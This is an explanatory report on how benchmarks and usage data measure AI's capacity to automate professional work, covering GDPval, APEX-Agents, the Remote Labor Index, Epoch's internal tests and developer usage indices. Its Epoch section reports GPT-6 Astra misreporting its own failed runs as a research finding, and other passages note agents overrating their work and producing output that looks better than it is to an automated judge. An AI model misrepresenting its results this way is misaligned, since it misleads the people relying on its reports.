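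High scores on GDPval's public tasks may also overstate the models' ability. Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks with working professionals, has written an extension of GDPval with held-out tasks. Five leading models score between 79% and 86% on the original public tasks and between 58% and 65% on the extension. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 comes last of the five on the original and first on the extension. Harder tasks alone would probably lower the scores but leave the models in roughly the same order, so the change in ranking suggests that some models have improved more on the public tasks than on professional work in general, although five models are too few to be sure.

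### The cost of checking

Even a reliable win-or-tie rate isn't the share of labor that AI saves, because somebody has to check the work. Suppose a professional hands every task to a model, reviews the result, and redoes the whole task when the result isn't good enough. If the task takes a person H hours, the review takes R hours, and the model succeeds with probability w, the expected time is

R + (1 − w) × H.

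If a task takes 7 hours of human work and 1 hour of review, then at GPT-5.2 Pro's rate of 0.74 the expected time is 1 + 0.26 × 7, or about 2.8 hours, a saving of 60%. Using the model saves time only if its rate is greater than the review time divided by the human work time, which is about 0.14 in this case.

Patwardhan and colleagues used the same formula, adding the few minutes the model needs, but their measured times are less favorable. On the public tasks, professionals took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and the review took 109 minutes. A model therefore has to succeed more than 27% of the time to make the work faster, and GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, made it slower.

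The table applies the formula to both sets of times. It leaves out the model's own running time and treats the published rates as w.

| Success rate (w) | Hours saved, with 7 hours of work and 1 of review | Hours saved, with the paper's measured times |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | −2% | −14% |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 25% | 12% |
| 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 60% | 47% |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 71% | 58% |
| 100% | 86% | 73% |

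These savings are far smaller than those that drew attention when the benchmark came out. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) said that models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, but acknowledged that this left out human oversight. In the GDPval paper's analysis, GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper if nobody checked its work, but only 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper if someone reviewed its one attempt and redid the work when necessary.

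Based on the times measured in the paper, reviewing all of a model's work would still take 27% of the labor even if the model never failed. Raising the success rate from 85% to 100% would save less time than ending the review. An employer might decide to end it task by task, once failures are rare enough and do little enough damage, but a win-or-tie rate doesn't show when that will be.

The formula also assumes that every output the expert ranked below the professional's was unusable, which is too strict. OpenAI had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic, a category that covers things like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. They most often found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of cases they thought the model's version was better. If an employer had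 redone only the bad and catastrophic work, GPT-5 would have saved about 55% of the hours instead of 12%, so the employer's standard can matter as much as several generations of models.

Other simplifications make the saving look too large. Reviewers miss some errors, and the formula leaves out the consequences of those errors. Models also do worse on longer tasks, so failures are more common on the work that takes longest to redo. If half the tasks take 2 hours and the model succeeds at 90% of them, while the other half take 12 hours and it succeeds at 58%, the average task still takes 7 hours and the average success rate is still 74%. With an hour of review, however, the expected time is about 3.6 hours instead of 2.8, and the saving falls from 60% to 48%. On the other hand, the paper leaves out the time supervisors often spend reviewing a professional's work, which makes AI look less useful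 than it is.

When AI saves time on tasks like these, it reduces the need for workers only in proportion to the share of their time the tasks take up. If the tasks take up half of a job and AI saves 60% of the hours spent on them, each unit of output takes 30% less labor. The effect on employment then depends on demand for the output.

### Clean tasks and messy workplaces

Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful in practice as they improve on GDPval, but they don't think a high score would mean that AI can replace a professional. In each task, the model gets a single prompt and produces a single set of files. The prompt contains only relevant information, and all of it except what the model can look up online. An office worker, by contrast, has to work out what a manager wants, find the right version of a document among many, and deal with comments on a draft. Brand and Burnham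 argue that if models saturated the test, professionals would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers have begun to do.

OpenAI acknowledges these limits, and one of its experiments suggests they matter. Researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, removing details such as where to find a figure in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The score also depends on how testers run the model. A prompt that made GPT-5 inspect its files before submitting them, together with some technical changes, raised its win rate by five points. *GDPVAL*, an independent review (amaarora, 2025), points out that OpenAI hasn't published the full software it used to run the models, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the results.

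Part of the test is also going out of date. More than half of the tasks involve research, usually on the live web, and about 5% are set on a date that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

Epoch's review compares GDPval with two other tests. The Remote Labor Index is built from real freelance projects, and the best model at the time scored 4% on it. APEX-Agents, which Mercor published in January 2026, adds some of the mess that GDPval leaves out. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take an expert about two hours each. The model works in a simulated office full of files and applications, many of them irrelevant. To decide whether a leak exposed personal data under EU law, for example, it has to find the right documents among files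 on an unrelated client and the privacy laws of other countries.

An AI judge checks each result against a list of criteria. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), an independent study that uses the benchmark, explains that a model passes only if its result meets all of them. This standard differs from GDPval's, because a professional's work might not meet every criterion.

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, reported a best score of 24.0%, which had risen to 30% when Brand and Burnham wrote in February. By June it was 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). The same list gives GPT-5.5, whose win-or-tie rate on GDPval was 84.9%, a score of 38.4% on APEX-Agents. The messy office setting doesn't account for the whole difference, since APEX-Agents also covers fewer professions, its tasks were revised to make them harder, and it gives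 no credit for partial success. Still, GDPval alone would have made the model look much closer to doing a banker's or lawyer's work unaided.

The difference has been a poor predictor of how long models would remain unable to do that work. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* now lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, more than three times the best score in January. Mercor revised the benchmark in September, so the early and late scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of the increase. If these jobs were protected because the work is messy, that protection may not last long.

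Reliability remains a weakness. Mercor (2026) found that on some tasks a model would untangle confusing messages in one run and not even look for the information it needed in the next. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model, passed all four of its attempts on 56.3% of the tasks. If the attempts were independent, that would require a success rate of about 87% per attempt, higher than any model on the leaderboard has reached. So a model that fails a task once is probably more likely than average to fail it again. This weakens the GDPval paper's more optimistic estimate, which assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. In that estimate, professionals keep asking GPT-5 for new versions until one is good enough, and they finish 1.39 times faster.

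### How much warning would there be?

Scores on a few hundred tasks can't show whether AI improves everywhere at once or takes over one kind of work after another. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, addresses this question with a much broader sample. The first version, from March 2026, covered over 3,000 O*NET tasks, and a revision in July extended it to 6,648. The researchers had GPT-4 pick out tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, then wrote realistic examples of them. They gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

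Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers reached that minimum. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Legal work had the lowest success rate, at 50%.

The title refers to two ways in which AI might advance. In a crashing wave, models go quickly from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they get somewhat better at everything. To tell these apart, Mertens and colleagues measured how fast success falls as tasks get longer. They fitted the equation

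P(success) = Λ(α + β log₁₀ T),

where T is the time the task takes a person and Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A strongly negative β means that AI does well on short tasks and badly on long ones, with a narrow band in between. As models improve, that band moves to longer tasks and the work inside it suddenly becomes automatable. If β is near zero, success hardly depends on length, and improvement lifts all tasks together.

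The MIT researchers estimate β at −0.27, which means that making a task ten times as long would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. Data from METR, a research group that tests AI mainly on software and research tasks, give a β of −1.08, which would lower it to about 34%. The MIT researchers think the kind of work probably explains the difference, because METR's tasks tend to have one correct result while most office tasks don't. Newer models in the MIT study improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks.

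On tasks that take about an hour and a half, success rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the pace continued, models would do most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. In the March version, Mertens and colleagues had projected 80 to 95% by 2029. They conclude that governments have several years to prepare. They add that moving to a different kind of text-based work offers workers little protection when AI is improving at all of it.

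This is the most reassuring evidence on warning time so far, but it depends on conditions much like GDPval's. Every task was self-contained, the researchers supplied the information, and the models were told to answer in no more than 700 words. The newest models in the study date from 2025. Employment could also fall abruptly even if capability rises smoothly, because a firm may keep its staff until AI can take over a whole bundle of tasks.

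The pace is even less certain than the shape. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. In their data, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. On GDPval, the best model's loss rate against professionals fell from 52.4% in September 2025 to 15.1% in April 2026, halving about every four months. Some of that speed may come from developers focusing on a well-known public test, as Mercor's held-out tasks suggest. But scores on APEX-Agents have also risen much faster than the trend in Mertens and colleagues' data would predict, so their upper bound is probably too low.

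Suppose employers hand a type of task to AI once it fails less than 10% of the time, and it now fails 30% of the time. Its failure rate would fall below 10% in three and a half to four and a half years at the MIT study's pace, or in about six months at GDPval's pace.

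## Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's test on its own jobs

GPT-5.5 had a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% on GDPval but succeeded on only 6.3% of the whole freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The projects are longer and the standard is stricter, which explains part of the difference, but the two tests also cover different kinds of work.

### How the index works

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI released the index in October 2025. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe buying most of the projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who had already done the work. The 240 projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, product design, game development, video animation and data analysis. On average, a project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and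 cost $633, but half took 11.5 hours or less and half cost $200 or less.

Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished work. One project is to redesign a client's engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. Working without help, the AI has to produce a 3D model of the ring and photorealistic images of it in rose and yellow gold.

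Three people then compare the AI's version with the freelancer's, and each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most of them judge the AI's version at least as good as the freelancer's. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

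The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval. This is weak evidence that the judging is reliable, because two judges who each rejected 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex. They audited every deliverable the judges accepted, which should catch false successes but not false failures.

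The index leaves out work that requires contact with a client (such as tutoring), work done in a team (such as project management), and work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking). An AI that scored 100% might therefore be worse than people at a good deal of remote work.

Many of the projects in the index are visual or audio work that people do in specialist software. Writing, research and programming, which models do best, make up a much smaller part of the index than of earlier tests. GPT-5.5's 6.3% is therefore poor evidence of how well it would do office work, such as a long assignment from an accountant or a lawyer.

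The index also has too few projects per category, about ten on average, to rank occupations by risk. Mazeika and colleagues chose Upwork's categories over O*NET's because Upwork's fit freelance work better, but this makes the results harder to connect to employment statistics.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. These six were fairly small, and freelancers had charged $1,720 for them in total, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects.

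The agents' few successes included making sound effects for a video game, separating vocals from music, designing logos and writing reports. Their failures were often obvious. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes, and a house could look different from one view to the next. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%.

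Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 later raised the record to 4.17%, or ten projects, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Even Fable 5 failed on most projects. Its engagement ring was far better than earlier models' but had crude prongs. The center says none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it displays would pass as finished work. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed and had no surface textures.

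Early reports, such as Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the testers had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, those 22 were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so leaving them out probably made little difference. The current score of 15.8% means 38 successes out of 240, which suggests that the testers later finished the run and accepted three more projects.

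Scale AI gives no margin of error for these scores. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 would be about 12% to 21%. Chance can't plausibly explain the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, but it could explain the earlier increase from six successes to ten.

Fable 5's score still appears to be the highest published, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since. Slow human judging may be one reason. At an average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation, three judges need about 137 hours between them to assess one model on every project, and Scale Labs acknowledges that this makes frequent testing difficult. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the testers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page rates the benchmark "Not enough info", rather than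 verified or flawed.

### Better models and better conditions

The testers ran Manus and Fable 5 under different conditions. In 2025, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. For the July 2026 results, the testers ran the models in their developers' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and let them operate a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications. Each agent could work on a project for up to 24 hours and use a powerful graphics chip. The testers also raised the budget to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5 because Anthropic charges more for it.

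The most useful addition may have been a second agent that acted as a critic. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrate their own work, so the testers had the critic open the files and compare them with the brief. The first agent then revised the work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The center says this improved the results but doesn't give a figure.

Such details can make a large relative difference when scores are low. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through text commands and 0.8% when it used a screen and mouse, a difference of only two projects.

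Nobody can say exactly how much of the later increase came from better models, because the leaderboard lists the older ones with their scores from earlier setups. The best score rose 1.7-fold between Manus and Opus 4.6, before the July changes. It then doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, as both the model and the conditions improved. Fable 5 scored 1.9 times as high as Opus 4.8 in nearly the same conditions. Even if better conditions explain all of the doubling, better models account for roughly a threefold rise.

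That estimate is also slightly too favorable to the models in other ways. Opus 4.6 ran in a newer Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, and Fable 5 had three times Opus 4.8's budget. But the testers set both budgets high enough that few projects would reach the limit, so the extra money probably explains little of Fable 5's lead.

Employers can also buy better software and longer running times, so these gains matter as much for jobs as gains from better models, but they may be harder to repeat. The sixfold rise can continue into next year only if testers find further improvements as large as the critic and the professional software, or if models improve fast enough to make up the difference.

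### The automated judge

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that would let it publish scores much more often. The judge opens both versions of a project in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate on four older models matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

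| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overstated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold and Opus 4.8's more than twofold. It still ranked the models nearly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The center attributes the overstatement to current agents being bad at operating professional software, which a judge has to do competently to find the faults. A judge that looked only at GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, for example, would miss the broken 3D model behind it.

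This is a serious problem for any warning system based on a fixed level of automation. A government that planned to act at 15% would have acted on GPT-5.5's automated score when the true rate was about 6%. Checking the automated judge against human graders beforehand wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because the judge was accurate on older models. Newer models seem to produce work that looks better than it is, so testers would need to recheck the judge with every generation. An automated judge is safer for ranking models, though it made the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 look much smaller than human graders found.

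### Project length

Many forecasts of AI progress use time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% in METR's estimates. This approach assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. If that were true of paid work in general, a government could expect AI to automate one-hour jobs first and week-long jobs much later.

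The Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long they had taken the freelancer and found that newer models' success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. A skilled person can transcribe music or playtest a real-time game quickly, but models still can't do either well. They can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. The length of task a model can handle therefore doesn't predict which freelance work AI will take over first.

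The MIT study of office tasks also found that success depended only weakly on task length, and its researchers took this as a sign that AI would improve gradually at everything. The index gives less reason to expect gradual change, because success varies greatly with the kind of work. AI could take over audio editing suddenly while hardly affecting architecture, even if length made no difference in either.

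The flat trend is also uncertain. Fable 5 had 38 successes and the other new models had fewer, so there are few successes at each project length. The overall trend could also hide declines within fields. If programming projects tend to be long and easy for AI, while music transcriptions tend to be short and hard, success rates could fall with length in both fields and still look flat overall. The center says the pattern may change as models improve.

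### When a client would switch

The formula used for GDPval also fits a client who tries AI on every project and pays a freelancer to redo the failures. A 29-hour project with 3 hours of review and a success rate of 15.8% takes

3 + (1 − 0.158) × 29 ≈ 27.4 hours,

a saving of about 5%. Because the review takes about 10% of the project's hours, AI has to succeed on more than 10% of projects to save any time. Fable 5 was the first model above that line.

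| Success rate | Hours saved, with 3 hours of review | Hours saved, with 1 hour of review |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Manus) | −8% | −1% |
| 4.17% (Opus 4.6) | −6% | 1% |
| 8.3% (Opus 4.8) | −2% | 5% |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | 5% | 12% |
| 30% | 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 47% |

The three hours are an assumption. The index's judges needed only 11.4 minutes, but they could compare the work with the freelancer's version, which a client using AI would not have.

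The formula also leaves out the cost of the AI. The freelancers charged an average of about $22 an hour. If review costs the same, trying Fable 5 first saves about $100 of freelance work per project and adds $66 of review, so the client gains only if the AI costs less than about $34 per project. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150. Spending that much each time would cost the client about 18% more than hiring freelancers for everything. At mid-2026 prices, then, 15.8% was probably too low to justify sending every project to AI first.

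But a modest improvement could change that decision abruptly. Imagine a design agency that will reorganize its work around AI only if doing so saves at least 20% of its hours, because retraining staff and changing its processes are expensive. With 3 hours of review, AI must succeed on just over 30% of projects. A rise from 29% to 31% adds only two percentage points to the saving, but the agency goes from not using AI to using it on every project. If many agencies have similar costs, they may switch at about the same time.

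An average automation rate of 15.8% could also be consistent with large job losses in a few types of work, if AI is already good enough at them. Suppose all of Fable 5's successes came from one-fifth of the projects, and clients could recognize those projects in advance. Its success rate on that fifth would be 79%. Clients who used it only there would save 69% of the hours on those projects, or about 14% of the total instead of 5%. If prices fell in proportion and the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, employment in that type of work would fall by about 44%, while other freelancers would be unaffected.

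Freelancers may also be affected earlier than employees. A client who buys one project at a time can switch to AI for the next without dismissing anyone, and can switch back if the result is bad.

### Epoch's test on its own jobs

The automation rate counts each project as a success or a failure. The Remote Labor Index also has Elo ratings, based on which of two models' versions better satisfies the brief, but these don't show which requirements the work failed to meet. Epoch AI has tried a more detailed test on its own staff's work. In February 2026, its *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed that people regularly give AI a set of tasks from their own jobs. Anson Ho, the researcher who tried it, found that AI failed all of his tasks, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

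Epoch expanded the idea into its Epoch Automation Reports. For the October 2026 edition, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model got about as much context as a new hire, its own workspace, and a Google account. Each had one attempt per task and no human help. The models therefore had to find some of the information they needed, whereas GDPval's tasks supply most of it.

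In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to that point, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

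Some of the errors would be hard for a hurried manager to spot. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was studying could generate, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had made a simple one. The leading models did better on well-defined work such as programming and data analysis.

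In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks. None met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

Epoch is one small research organization, and its tasks can't represent all office work. The tests are still useful because the employer sets the standard and knows what it would accept. They also suggest why a steady rise in ability might have a sudden effect. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, the model meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 90% it does so about 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. Real errors tend to occur together, so the actual change would be less steep, but most of the gain in usable work would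 still come as the chance of meeting each requirement nears 100%.

One of Epoch's tasks has already reached that point. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates making these charts in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect larger economic effects as more tasks follow. Epoch is still hiring, and it advertised openings in research, design, product and media in the same newsletter that announced the October results.

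Removing such tasks makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it makes the average score less useful as a warning. If Epoch handed one task to AI every month and replaced it in the test with a harder one, the score could stay at 65% while its staff did less and less of their original work.

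## The Anthropic Economic Index and other developers' usage data

Logs of what people ask AI products to do are the closest thing to an economy-wide record of which tasks people have handed to AI. Anthropic has published statistics from its logs since February 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have released their own studies. Unlike benchmarks, usage data can show whether people use AI for the work it can do. It is useful as an early indicator of job losses only if heavy use in an occupation comes before losses there, and the evidence for that is limited.

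### How Anthropic counts work

Anthropic samples conversations with Claude and requests to its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. It treats the conversations as consumer use and the API requests as mostly business use (Anthropic, 2026). To classify the samples, researchers have Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts, such as whether the user is working or studying, how much the user leaves to Claude, and whether Claude succeeds (Anthropic, *Economic primitives*, 2026).

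The index assigns each conversation one O*NET task and counts it toward the occupation that task belongs to. If a florist asks Claude to fix a broken page on her website, the conversation counts as web development, because the log doesn't record her occupation.

Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people divide the work with Claude. It counts use as augmenting when the user learns something, works through a task with Claude, or gets feedback. It counts use as automating when the user gives an instruction and leaves Claude to carry it out ("translate this document"). It also counts feedback loops as automating, such as when a user has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual version, though these could go in either group. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) counts feedback loops as augmenting and reports that 21.3% of interactions in Anthropic's public data were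 automating. Feedback loops made up another 32.5%, so the figure would be about 54% under Anthropic's definition.

The split between augmenting and automating use depends heavily on the product. Anthropic reports that in November 2025, augmenting use made up just over half of conversations in the Claude app, while automating use dominated API traffic. The app sample contained over 3,000 different tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations.

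### The June 2026 edition

The June 2026 edition appears to be the latest, since in mid-November Anthropic's dashboard for the index still listed June 26 as its last update. Earlier editions each used a seven-day sample. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, classifies what each one produces, and breaks the data down by month. Continuous data could help with early warning, provided Anthropic publishes it promptly. So far it has mostly shown people's routines. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

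The findings on delegation matter more for jobs. Someone writing a blog post in the Claude app or Cowork typically goes back and forth with Claude 13 times, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Across all outputs, Anthropic rates Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to people delegating more when doing the same tasks. A rise in automation could therefore come from customers switching products rather than from AI learning to do new work. An employer may need less of a writer's time in either case, but only the new ability would show up on a benchmark.

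Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 of them to their usage data. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within 12 months. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, and more than a third saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs. These are the opinions of keen users, about 30% of whom work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. Only 12% are women. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Delegating may make workers more valuable, but Anthropic says it can't entirely rule out that enthusiasts simply delegate more.

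### Observed exposure

In March 2026, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory used the index to score occupations on what they call observed exposure (*Labor market impacts of AI*, 2026). A task counts as covered if a language model could speed it up, according to the 2023 exposure ratings, and it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Authorizing drug refills, for example, meets only the first condition, because Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen Claude do it.

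Fully automated use of a covered task gets a weight of 1, and augmenting use a weight of 0.5. An uncovered task gets 0. The occupation's score is the average of these weights, with each task counting in proportion to the time workers spend on it:

observed exposure = Σ (share of time × weight).

Suppose a worker spends 40% of the time on tasks that people automate with Claude, 30% on tasks where Claude helps, and 30% on tasks that it doesn't cover. The score is

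0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55.

If automating use eliminated the worker's time on a task and augmenting use halved it, this score would equal the share of labor that AI saves. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, and prices that fall in proportion to labor, employment in the job would then drop by about a third. But a task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if they are a small minority of the occupation. If only a fifth of the work on each covered task went through AI, the labor saving would be 11%, and employment would drop by about 6%.

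Very different jobs can also share a score. A job with 55% automating use and 45% uncovered work scores 0.55, and so does a job with 10% automating use and 90% augmenting use. People in the first job still do nearly half the work without AI, which may protect their jobs for years, while the second job already involves AI in every task.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the measure involves judgment at every step, including how much use is enough and how much to discount augmenting use. They report that the ranking of occupations barely changes when they make these choices differently. This supports using the measure to list the most affected jobs but not to set a fixed trigger level, because a different choice can raise or lower every score without changing the ranking.

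### What the scores show about jobs

AI use remains far below what the 2023 ratings say is feasible. Computer and mathematical occupations score 94% on those ratings, but Massenkoff and McCrory put their observed exposure at 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at about 75%. Customer service representatives come next, and their main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic, which suggests that companies are building Claude into their support systems. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, score zero. According to Jadhav and Danve, only 67 of 756 occupations score above 0.30 and the median is zero, which means the measure can't rank the less exposed half of occupations.

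Massenkoff and McCrory compared the scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of observed exposure, projected growth is 0.6 points lower. An occupation at 75% would grow 4.5 points less over ten years than one at zero, which is far short of economic disruption. The 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship. Massenkoff and McCrory see the link as slight validation of the scores, but even that may be generous, because the projections are forecasts with an unimpressive record.

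The test for actual harm compares unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% whose exposure score is zero. The gap has hardly changed since ChatGPT came out. The test would detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment relative to the other group's, so it would easily catch a white-collar recession in which unemployment among the most exposed doubled from 3% to 6%. But one percent of a quarter of the US labor force is roughly 400,000 people, so the test could miss a good deal of displacement.

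The most exposed workers and the unexposed also differ in ways unrelated to AI. Just before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed earned 47% more than the unexposed, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed, who are more likely to work in person. Another shock that affected graduates and manual workers differently could be mistaken for an effect of AI or could hide a real one.

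The only sign of harm is that workers aged 22 to 25 began entering highly exposed occupations less often in 2024. Their job-finding rate in these occupations has averaged 14% lower since ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. Workers over 25 show no such decline. Young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.

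Even if AI caused this decline, observed exposure did not forecast it, because Massenkoff and McCrory calculated the scores from Claude use in August and November 2025, the year after hiring began to diverge. Once later employment data are available, a fair test would check whether the occupations they ranked highest in March 2026 lost more jobs from then on than education or past trends would predict.

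### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

Other developers count usage differently. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025) covers 1.5 million conversations, all on consumer plans. About 70% of the queries were unrelated to work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. In Microsoft's *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) assigned each Copilot conversation to every work activity it involved, to estimate where AI could be useful as well as count uses. They also scored the user's goal separately from what the AI did. If someone asks how to repair a pump, for example, the user's goal is a repair, but the AI only gives advice.

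In July 2026, OpenAI addressed one of the main weaknesses of usage data by linking messages to users' self-reported occupations. *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) draws on more than 800,000 messages from US users. Most work messages were generic, such as requests for help with an email. Of the work messages that were specific to an occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's. In the full report, *Work at the Frontier*, that share ranges from 28% to 77% across eight occupations.

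This finding undermines the assumption that people who bring an analyst's task to an AI product are analysts. But that mistake may be useful for measuring displacement. OpenAI gives the example of a salesperson who explores customer data that might once have gone to an analyst. If enough salespeople do that, the company may hire fewer analysts, and an index that attributes these conversations to analysts will have correctly identified the affected job.

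In the largest of these studies, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) grouped about 15 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026 and matched the groups to occupations and tasks. In the median occupation with any AI use, people used it for 21% of tasks. People used it for more than three-quarters of tasks in only 3% of occupations. For non-routine mental work, such as design or testing hypotheses, fewer than 10% of conversations were attempts to automate a task from start to finish.

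| Study | Sample | How it assigns work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude apps and API, sampled daily | One task per conversation | Other developers' customers |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations | One activity per message | Business accounts |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Over 800,000 ChatGPT messages | By task, with the user's stated occupation | Users outside the US |
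| Microsoft, 2025 | 200,000 Copilot conversations from 2024 | All relevant activities | Everything since 2024 |
| Google, July 2026 | 15 million Gemini and AI search interactions | One task per group of similar conversations | Paid API use, including by large companies |

These choices lead to different estimates of how AI is used in the same economy. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared three of the developers' data sets with a survey of US workers, run in four waves of about 5,000 people. The survey listed the ten most important tasks in each worker's occupation, and workers reported which ones they did and which they used AI for. The survey's distribution of AI use had a correlation of 0.34 with Anthropic's, 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. The developers' data sets also differed from each other, with a correlation of only 0.08 between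 Anthropic's and Microsoft's.

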